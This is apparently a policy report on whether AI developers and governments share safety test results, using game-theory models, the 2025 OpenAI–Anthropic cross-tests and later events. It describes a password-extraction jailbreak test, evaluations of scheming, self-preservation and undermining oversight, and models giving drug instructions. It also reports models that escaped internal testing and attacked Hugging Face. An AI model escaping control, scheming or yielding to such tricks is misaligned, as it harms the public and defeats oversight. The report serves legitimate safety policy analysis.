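The warning passes the test. Adding the method makes the disclosure fail, because it saves A only another $10 million and gives away another $60 million. That loss may arise because the same elicitation techniques would help B build better agents. The method could also reach attackers, and Thurnherr warns that leaked evaluation methods could help malicious actors bring out the abilities the tests were meant to detect. If that happened, the chance of an accident might not fall at all.

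A counts only its own losses. If a leak would cost everyone else $20 billion, giving B the method would save them another $100 million on average, which is more than the lead is worth to A. But A would still keep the method to itself unless someone paid it more than $50 million to disclose it.

### What a warning reveals about progress

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, explains how a bare warning could lead to a cost like the $10 million in the second row, even though it contains no technical secrets. Laboratories with more advanced models find dangerous abilities more often, so reporting one also suggests that the laboratory is ahead. A competitor may respond by bringing forward its next training run. As evidence that companies react to such news, Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within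 days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

In Ding's model, a laboratory with verifiable evidence of a danger either publishes a warning or stays silent. A warning lets outside defenders reduce the risk, for example by patching software, but the rival may then speed up, which raises the risk again. Advanced laboratories lose the most when the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. The rival knows this and infers less progress from a voluntary warning than from a compulsory one. If the rival sped up after every warning, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that the remaining warnings would come mostly from laboratories that gave it little reason to speed up. Unless the rewards for warning are large, the rival therefore speeds up only some of the time.

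In Ding's example, the laboratory would lose 25 units in an accident, and an outside body, such as a government, may pay the laboratory to publish warnings. Without any reporting, the chance of an accident is 3.6%.

| Payment for a warning | Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in the chance of an accident (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 38% | −0.039 |
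| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel as well | 8% | −0.159 |

Unpaid warnings always reduce the risk in this model, because the laboratory would suffer from the accident too and wouldn't speak up if it expected the warning to do more harm than good. A small payment persuades the laboratory to share useful warnings it would otherwise have withheld. If the payment is large, the laboratory shares more warnings, but they provoke so much racing that everyone would be safer with none. Letting laboratories also report confidentially to defenders gives the best result, even though the confidential reports reach fewer defenders in this example.

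The confidential channel looks so good partly because Ding assumes it never leaks. The model also has only two laboratories, each making one decision. Defenders do all the repairs, so the model leaves out the main benefit in the password example, that B fixes its own product. Ding acknowledges that the guarantee about unpaid warnings fails if a warning protects mainly the laboratory's own customers while the rival's haste endangers other people.

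### Repeated exchange

Companies that test new models every few months can also trade results. In each round, both companies decide whether to share or withhold. Three payoffs matter:

- T, for "temptation", is what a company gets if it withholds while the other shares.
- R, for "reward", is what each gets if both share.
- P, for "punishment", is what each gets if both withhold.

If T is greater than R and R is greater than P, each company would rather receive results without giving any, but both prefer mutual sharing to no sharing. In a single round, withholding is tempting. Over many rounds, each company can share at first and threaten to stop permanently if the other ever withholds. Game theorists call this strategy a "grim trigger".

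Whether the threat works depends on how much the companies care about later rounds. Let d be the weight on the future, meaning what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth now. A company that always shares gets R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A company that withholds gets T once and P ever after, or T + dP/(1 − d). Sharing is at least as good if

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At a weight of 0.6, sharing is worth 7.5 and withholding 6.5, so the exchange continues. At 0.4, sharing is worth 5 and withholding about 5.7, so it breaks down.

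The weight a developer gives the next exchange depends on how likely that exchange is to happen, as well as on the developer's patience. If a developer sees a 60% chance that the race will end first, the weight can't be above 0.4, however patient the developer is. The threat of retaliation is therefore a poor basis for sharing among companies that expect somebody to win soon.

It is also a poor basis if cheating is hard to notice. If B takes two rounds to discover that A is withholding, A collects T twice, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5). A can easily withhold test results unnoticed, because B doesn't know which tests A has run.

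In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a similar effect in a model of two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and if the better model gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms can either race or "pace", which means keeping level with safety research. The threat of permanent racing can sustain pacing only if both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing. When firms keep their newest models internal before release, a firm that breaks from pacing can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough.

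Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development. If the disaster rate is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that firms can't sustain pacing at disaster rates below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, they could settle into racing or pacing, and above 1, all-out racing is no longer stable. If safety research moves at 80% of the maximum speed, the thresholds fall to 0.2 and 0.4.

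If sharing test results speeds up safety research, it could therefore make restraint more likely. But the model can't be used to estimate how much, because its firms can't influence the speed of safety research. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that would each stop if and only if the other did. When they can't observe each other properly, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the other will stop first.

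These threats are unnecessary if sharing is profitable by itself. A's password warning earns A $30 million whether or not B sends anything back. A doesn't need to trust, monitor or punish B, and will keep sending such warnings even if relations get worse, as long as doing so is still profitable. But A can't use the warnings to bargain, because B knows that A would hurt itself by stopping.

Which kind of sharing is possible depends on the payoffs, and people disagree about them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that countries developing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that the benefits of racing may be smaller than they look and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If so, the payoff from cheating while the other side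 cooperates (T) may be lower than the payoff when both cooperate (R), and a country would have no reason to cheat on an exchange.

The two sides of a bargain also don't have to give the same thing. In *The IAEA Solution*, the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and the country that is ahead shares other technical discoveries in return. Such a bargain might suit a developer whose competitor has few test results worth having.

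### Silence as bad news

Customers, investors and regulators also read test results, and they may draw conclusions when a company publishes none. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that this can push nearly every company to disclose, even those with poor results.

Suppose each company knows the quality of its model on a scale from 0 to 100, and all qualities are equally likely. Customers pay according to the quality they expect, and a company can prove its quality at no cost. If every company stays silent, customers expect 50. Companies above 50 then gain by disclosing, which leaves only the lower half silent, with an average of 25. Now companies above 25 gain by disclosing, and the average of the rest falls to 12.5. Economists call this process "unraveling", and it continues until every company except the worst gains by disclosing.

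If disclosure has a cost, lower-quality companies stay silent. Suppose that proving quality costs 10 points, perhaps for an outside tester. A company at the cut-off, x, does equally well by disclosing, which leaves it with x − 10, or by staying silent, which earns it the silent companies' average, x/2. So x − 10 = x/2, and x = 20. Companies below 20 stay silent, and customers correctly expect about 10 from them. At a cost of 50 or more, nobody discloses. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) credits Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) with working out this kind of cut-off, and proves that complete disclosure is possible only if practically no company's cost exceeds the value it has to reveal.

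AI developers that share test results also give away some of their lead, and in Ding's model the most advanced laboratories lose the most by sharing. A laboratory that stays silent about a dangerous ability could therefore be far ahead. People may also disagree about which results are good. Proof that a model can break into computer networks would alarm a regulator but might please an investor.

Unraveling also requires that claims can be checked. If they can't, a company with a quality of 15 will claim 90, and customers will learn to ignore the number. A good company then gains nothing by disclosing its quality, and customers can no longer infer that a silent company is a bad one. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, notes that his results depend on managers being able to make verifiable announcements. The 70% score in the biology example doesn't meet that condition,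 since competitors would have to take it on trust.

Doubt about whether a company ran a test at all can be just as damaging. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. One answer is that shareholders can't be sure the manager has any, so a manager who withholds bad news can be mistaken for one who has no news.

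Suppose that only 50 of 100 AI companies have tested their models, that disclosure is free, and that an untested company can't prove it ran no test. The untested companies have an average quality of 50. If tested companies stay silent when they score below about 41, roughly 21 of them will do so, with an average of about 21. The average quality of all 71 silent companies is then also about 41, so no tested company gains by switching between silence and disclosure. Two-fifths of the tested companies are hiding their results, and customers can't tell them from the untested ones. Even if 90 of the 100 companies had tested their models, those scoring below about 24 would stay silent.

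*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes the same point about witnesses: a listener who doesn't know how much a witness knows can't infer much from what the witness leaves out. AI developers can also run ten tests and publish only the two most flattering results. A public list of the tests a developer has run would remove much of the doubt, even without the results. Ding proposes something similar, in which an oversight body or outside evaluator would keep a confidential log of compulsory evaluations and compare it with the public warnings.

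### Whether information makes a race safer

Telling a rival how capable a model is could make a race safer, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that it usually makes the race more dangerous. In the paper's model, each team is randomly assigned a skill level between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team's AI works. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

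For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum skill | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, teams that know nothing take full precautions, because cutting safety a little would win too few extra races to justify the danger. When each team knows only its own skill, the weaker ones take risks. When both skills are public, the leader chooses as much safety as it can while staying ahead. A leader 0.3 ahead sets its safety at 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster, whereas a leader 1 or more ahead can take full precautions. In the bottom row, where skill matters less than cutting corners, public information is safer than private information because a leader can see when it is far enough ahead to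 be careful.

Publishing a capability score moves the teams from the fourth column to the fifth. Running the test in private moves them from the third to the fourth, so the model also implies that developers are safer if they never find out what their own systems can do. That is hard to believe, and it points to the model's main weakness. The only information in the model is about who is ahead, but developers also learn from real evaluations what is dangerous about their systems and sometimes how to fix it. A refusal rate may give them this information without revealing much about skill.

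Another assumption is that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, also model two states that trade safety against performance, but let luck affect who wins. A number called "decisiveness" sets how much a small lead matters. With a decisiveness of 1, a state whose score is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time. This rises to 65% with a decisiveness of 6 and 88% with 20.

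Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information makes states compete less if it shows they are far apart, and cut more corners if it shows they are close. The second effect is stronger only if the race is decisive. In their main simulation, public information is more dangerous than private information above a decisiveness of about 6, and less dangerous below it. As in the earlier model, having no information is never more dangerous than having private information.

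Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and discovered the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have prevented much of the rush. In the space race the two countries really were close, and the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 made the United States hurry. These cases fit the theory, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and building too many missiles is not quite the same as neglecting safety.

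It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Small leads matter less if competitors catch up within months, and more if a slightly better model can speed up its developer's next one. The same capability scores could therefore be fairly safe to publish at one stage of the race and risky at another. Emery-Xu and colleagues also take the information as given, whereas a real developer decides what to reveal, as the laboratory does in Ding's model.

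Two other models suggest limits to what information can do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to lose on average by achieving AGI. Because these firms already expect to lose, another warning from a competitor might not slow them down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that firms may rush to release a product first, or hold back and learn from their rivals' experiments for free. Shared test results would probably make holding back more attractive. That could reduce the rush, but it could also leave each firm hoping that another will pay for the tests.

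### Inspection that exposes too much

A rival that doubts a test result may ask to check it. Governments have faced this problem in arms control, when a country promises not to build a weapon and its rival wants to inspect. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspection must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather use what it has learned to attack or out-arm the other.

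A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how the two can conflict. A secret weapons programme costs a country 0.4 a year, has a 20% chance of success each year, and is worth 10 if it succeeds, so cheating for a year gains the country 1.6 on average. But the country also risks losing the benefits of the agreement, which are worth 4. The other side withdraws them if the programme succeeds or if inspectors catch it first. If inspectors would catch a quarter of the programmes that have not yet succeeded, the chance of losing those benefits is 20% plus a quarter of 80%, or 40%. The expected loss is then 1.6, just enough to deter cheating. However, inspectors thorough enough to catch a quarter might also learn where the country's air defences are weak. If the country can safely admit only inspectors who would catch 15%, which is too few to deter cheating, no agreement is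 possible, even though both sides would benefit from one.

In the model, an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, however strong the temptation to cheat. Mistrust alone therefore doesn't prevent arms control. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s and early 2000s because it expected the United States to use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which a rival could count without inspections, but not armies or air forces.

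The arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but fear of exposure may not have caused all of it, since governments had other reasons to arm. Much of the evidence is what officials said about inspections, and a government that wanted to keep arming could have used fear of spying as an excuse. The model also assumes that both sides know how much an inspection would reveal, which would be hard to judge for something as new as a frontier AI system.

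A released AI model is a bit like a warship, because a competitor can buy access and test it without anyone's cooperation. An unreleased model, or a version without safeguards, is more like a weapons laboratory. To confirm the 70% score in the biology example, a competitor's testers would need to question the unprotected model, and they might learn much more about its abilities than the score. Developers therefore often have the most reason to keep rivals from checking the results that most need it.

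## Sharing between AI developers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic let each other test models they had already released. Each company used its own internal safety tests, and both published the results in late August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise "first-of-its-kind". In 2026 the two companies discussed a more formal arrangement but dropped it.

### The 2025 cross-tests

| | OpenAI testing Anthropic | Anthropic testing OpenAI |
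|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |
| Subjects | Obeying a developer's instructions over a user's, resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), hallucination, scheming | Sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, ability to undermine safety tests and oversight |

The list of Anthropic's subjects comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. OpenAI ran its tests on Claude through the public API, which any paying software developer can use. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, such as filters that block dangerous requests, because these would have interfered with the tests. The refusal behavior the models learned in training remained in place.

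One of OpenAI's tests hides a password in a model's private instructions and then tries to trick the model into revealing it. In one attempt, the user asked for an acrostic spelling out the password and added that the password was not "mushroom". Claude Opus 4 worked out what the user wanted and wrote an acrostic about mushrooms. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all had perfect scores on this test. In another exchange, Opus 4 recognized the trick and reasoned that it should return nothing, but included the password in its explanation of why. From the score alone, a developer would learn only that the model failed, while the transcript also shows what to fix.

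The other results were mixed. Claude was slightly better than o3 at following the developer when the user disagreed, and generally worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. When OpenAI tested whether the models made up facts, Claude refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more facts, so which company looks better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best on tests of scheming, which means secretly working against instructions.

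Anthropic found no model egregiously misaligned, according to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. It rated OpenAI's o3 as better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures, but found GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more willing than comparable Claude models to help with harmful requests. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that some of these models gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

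Each company published a result in which its competitor's model beat its own. That makes the reports more believable than a system card, in which a developer evaluates only its own models.

The scores are still hard to compare, as OpenAI warned. In the test of conflicting instructions, its testers gave Claude prompts they had already found to work against particular OpenAI models. OpenAI expected Claude to do well because it may have other weaknesses that nobody was looking for. Errors in automatic grading also distorted the scores. In one jailbreak test, Claude performed on par with o3 once OpenAI had allowed for these errors, so a competitor that received only the original score would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

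Both companies gave up less in the exercise than they might have. It covered only models that customers could already use, and by the time the reports came out OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it described as much better on several of the weak points. OpenAI studied the models' tendencies and did not try to estimate how likely they were to cause real-world harm. It illustrated its scores with selected transcripts. Neither company handed over trained parameters or an unreleased model.

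In return, each got a second opinion. OpenAI found that Anthropic's results mostly agreed with its own priorities, but it valued the tests in areas it had not concentrated on, such as whistleblowing and what Anthropic called "Bizarre Behavior". Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly afterwards in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. A tester that depends on the owner's permission can lose access at short notice, as CNSA's borrowers can.

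### The agreement that failed in 2026

In early or mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to run a series of tests on each other's models. The Information first reported the talks in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, and the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 listed the terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would get API access to models the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones, and would promise not to keep the other's data.

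*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that talks between the two companies reached the contract stage before they were abandoned. It is unclear which company proposed the deal, and neither appears to have explained why it failed. The idea became more popular afterward. Elon Musk suggested something similar at a conference, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

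Ehsan, who writes for investors, gives several reasons why a company's lawyers might advise against such a deal. A competitor that tests a model learns its weaknesses and could use its answers for distillation. If the competitor warns that the model is dangerous and the developer releases it anyway, anyone the model harms can use the warning as evidence in court. Musk thought the liability in that case "would be enormous".

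Given the reported terms, the first two reasons explain little. Anthropic can already buy access to OpenAI's released models and look for weaknesses, and a promise not to keep data would make distillation a breach of contract. Liability is a better explanation, because a binding programme of tests would regularly produce written warnings. But the companies had already published each other's faults in 2025, so fear of liability can't be the whole explanation.

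Ehsan concludes that cross-testing almost certainly can't remain voluntary, because the first company to agree to it acquires a paper trail that its competitors don't have. A rule that applied to everyone would remove that disadvantage, but it would also make releasing a model more expensive, which large companies can bear more easily than small ones. Two dominant companies that certify each other might also keep competitors out without improving safety much.

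The agreement would also have missed some of the most worrying models. On 16 July 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The models had escaped from internal testing. An agreement that covered only products on sale would not have let Anthropic examine them beforehand.

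### Competition law and trade secrets

Competition law is the objection that companies and politicians raise most readily. It restricts what competitors may agree, and regulators are suspicious when rivals exchange information about prices or future products. Sharing a released model's refusal rate is very different from sharing a price. Sharing an unreleased model's capability score is riskier, because it gives competitors information about a future product. Agreeing to delay a model would be riskier still, because it limits what customers can buy.

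In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane pointed to airlines, which compete for passengers but help each other avoid crashes. Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for restraint in developing the most advanced systems. The three companies had discussed a joint standards body before Amodei's essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

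To remove the legal doubt, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies exchange information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured an exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. It was not yet law in mid-September. In 2015, Congress passed a similar exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats.

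An exemption could matter even if Lehane is right about the law. A policy chief's opinion does not bind a regulator, and a smaller company with cautious lawyers may prefer to say nothing. But the Banks–Schiff exemption would not help American and Chinese developers share with each other. One of its purposes is to help American companies protect themselves from Chinese ones.

Trade secrets are a harder problem. The law generally protects a secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it, so a developer that publishes an elicitation method can't later stop a competitor from using it. A confidentiality agreement preserves that protection, but the competitor's engineers will still know the method, and it would be hard to prove where they got an idea.

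One option is to let outsiders check the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to place independent evaluators from several organizations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify its safety practices and report incidents. A competitor could then learn that an outsider had checked a result without learning how the test worked. It would have to trust the evaluators, and the arrangement is so far only a plan.

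### The Frontier Model Forum

Some American developers already have a private channel for sensitive findings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an information-sharing agreement. It covers vulnerabilities, such as a new way to bypass a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model; and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

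In the terms used for lunar samples, this is an exchange within a club. Only members receive the information, and no Chinese developer was a member when the agreement began. The Forum does not publish a log of what members share, so outsiders can't tell how often they use the agreement or whether anyone has changed a model because of it.

The best-known example of sharing between AI developers is the joint effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to detect distillation, which Bloomberg reported. It shows that fierce competitors can set up a working channel for sharing information. This was an easy case, though, because all three companies lose when an outsider copies a model, and none of them gives away much by describing the copier's methods. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in its own unreleased model has much more reason to keep quiet.

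### System cards and disclosure laws

Most of what AI developers tell competitors about their safety tests is public. A system card for a leading American model typically reports the model's knowledge of biological and chemical weapons, its hacking ability, how often it fails to refuse harmful requests, and whether it deceives people or cheats on tasks. Some cards include results from outside testers. OpenAI also keeps a public web page of safety scores, which it updates when it releases models.

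System cards are AI's closest equivalent to the published lunar measurements. Anyone can read them, and the developer asks for nothing in return. But Che and colleagues released every lead measurement they used to date their rock. A system card mostly contains verdicts, scores and summaries of method, with a few transcript excerpts, so readers can seldom recalculate the results.

Readers cannot easily compare one company's card with another's because each developer chooses its own questions, grading and thresholds, and decides how intensively to test the model. The cross-tests removed some of these differences, since one company ran the same questions on both companies' models, but OpenAI still warned against strict comparisons. With the STREAM reporting standard, readers could at least see where the methods differ. Developers also usually publish a card when they release the model, which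 is too late for a competitor's warning to affect the release.

The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have released the trained parameters of many of their models, but their technical reports have usually contained much more about performance than about dangerous abilities. However, DeepSeek included safety tests with its 2025 article in *Nature* about its R1 model, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has published risk assessments of models from several developers. Chinese AI developers more often release a model and leave others to test it, whereas China's space agency kept the Chang'e-5 rock while Chinese laboratories published the measurements.

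This makes a simple ranking of openness misleading. An American competitor can run any test on a downloaded Chinese model, including tests with the safeguards removed, and doesn't need to trust the developer's figures. It can't do that with a closed American model, no matter how long its system card is. But somebody has to pay for those tests, and people may have downloaded the model thousands of times before the results are in.

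In Europe and parts of the United States, some disclosure is no longer a matter of choice.

| Law | What developers of the most powerful models must disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, including evaluation results, on request; serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and summaries of catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model | The public |
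| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of risks from using models internally | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | A safety framework | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | A state office |

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the AI Office a fuller safety report on each of their most powerful models. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), six American companies signed a separate set of voluntary safety commitments at the White House in September 2026.

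None of these laws requires a company to send its results to a competitor. Competitors get what the public gets, and the more sensitive material goes to officials. California also lets companies remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why. The laws do make it harder for a company to justify saying nothing about its testing. A large developer in California must tell the public whether it assessed a model for catastrophic risk, although it can still choose the tests.

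### The perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its record of how well its models predict text, information that developers normally keep to themselves. The record appeared in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also proposed that all developers use this measure to set safety limits.

Perplexity measures how well a language model, after the first stage of its training, predicts text it has not seen. Developers usually quote its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss is better. If the model gave probability *p* to the fragment that came next, the loss for that fragment is −ln *p*, and the loss for a whole text is the average over its fragments. OpenAI tests its models on its own private source code, which it keeps out of their training.

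| OpenAI models | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Models that began to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |

The losses come from The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), and the other two columns follow from them. A perplexity of 2.1 means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

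Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Pachocki admitted that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that this was a real drawback and thanked OpenAI for publishing the figures (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). OpenAI also stood to gain, because its proposal would turn a measure it has tracked since at least 2019 into the industry standard.

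Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied for the company 12 days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praised OpenAI's disclosure, noted that labs rarely share such data, and published Anthropic's own loss curve "in kind". He then explained why loss would make a poor limit by itself. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. Developers could therefore easily get round a limit on loss, and it might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought could be more dangerous. According to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026), by 8 December the two companies agreed on measuring but not on the limit.

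This exchange went remarkably smoothly. OpenAI published without demanding anything in return, and its closest competitor reciprocated in under two weeks, whereas Russia took 13 months to reciprocate China's sharing of 1.5 grams of lunar soil. Publishing a loss curve didn't require the lawyers and two signatures that the 2026 testing agreement needed. Similarly, Chinese laboratories could keep publishing measurements while the loans to American universities stalled.

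However, the two curves can't be compared directly, because each company measured its models on its own code. A loss of 0.8 at Anthropic could be better or worse than 0.8 at OpenAI. The companies therefore gave away less, but the figures can't be used to set a common limit until they agree on a shared text. Outsiders can't check the figures because the code is private. Loss also measures ability rather than safety, so comparable figures would mostly show who is ahead. In some models of AI races, knowing this makes both sides cut more corners.

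A shared test text would make the losses comparable, but it would have to stay out of every developer's training data. An outside body could hold it and run the measurements. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI's perplexity essay nor a later one by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman provides for outside checks, whereas Kaplan suggests in reply that evaluators be embedded in the companies. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", a claim that competitors also have to take on trust.

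### The cryptography announcement

Anthropic and OpenAI went to the US government first with the weaknesses that their unreleased models had found in internet cryptography. On 2 December, according to *AISN #87* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the government announced that AI companies had made "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems". Three days later, the companies published a joint statement that left out the methods and the names of the algorithms.

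A company that shares a loss curve may lose part of its lead, but the curve is of no use to criminals. A working attack on cryptography could harm banks, hospitals and governments outside the competition between AI companies, and replacing the vulnerable systems will take time. The companies therefore had good reason to withhold the methods even if neither cared about its lead. They also said they had restricted internal access to the findings.

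The claim could be checked even though the evidence was secret. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in December 2026 that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Other developers could therefore believe the warning without seeing the evidence, which they can't do with the loss curves.

It is unclear whether the two companies showed each other their methods. They had less reason than usual to hide them, because each had found weaknesses separately. Keeping the methods from everyone else may not protect the public for long. If two companies' models could find such weaknesses, a third company's probably can too, and that company might not go to a government first.

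## Sharing between governments

Government institutes nearly always test AI systems that someone else built, so a bad result harms them less than it would harm the developer. But they usually need the developer's permission to test an unreleased system, and they must decide which other governments may see the results. Friendly governments have mostly shared methods rather than results. Testers in the United States and China have examined models from both countries. The two governments have also held official talks, but the talks have produced no public agreement on test results.

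### The network of allied institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it after a 2025 meeting in San Diego, when Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name is fairly accurate, because the members have worked much more on how to test models than on what the tests show.

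In the first joint test by members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the American, British and Singaporean institutes evaluated Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They recorded details such as limits on answer length and used two software platforms so that members could see how differences in method affected the scores, according to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The second joint test, in February 2025, examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

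The third and largest exercise tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the exercise's two halves. Singapore led the first half, which tested for fraud and leaks of sensitive information with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two models acted as agents, two others graded them, and people checked the grades. The agents passed about 57% and 35% of the safety tests in their best languages. The best rate in an earlier exercise on ordinary conversation was about 99%, although the models and topics were different. The grading models disagreed with the human graders about a quarter of the time, usually because they were too lenient.

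Britain led the second half of the testing, which covered hacking. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU tested two open models on two public sets of hacking problems, then varied the settings. Doubling the amount of text the agents could use produced almost no extra successes. Making the output more random reduced one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. On between 13% and 40% of the tasks they failed, the agents ran into faults in the test machines, which may have caused some of the failures. If friendly institutes have this much trouble getting a reliable score, a rival government has good reason to ignore any score that comes without a full description of the method.

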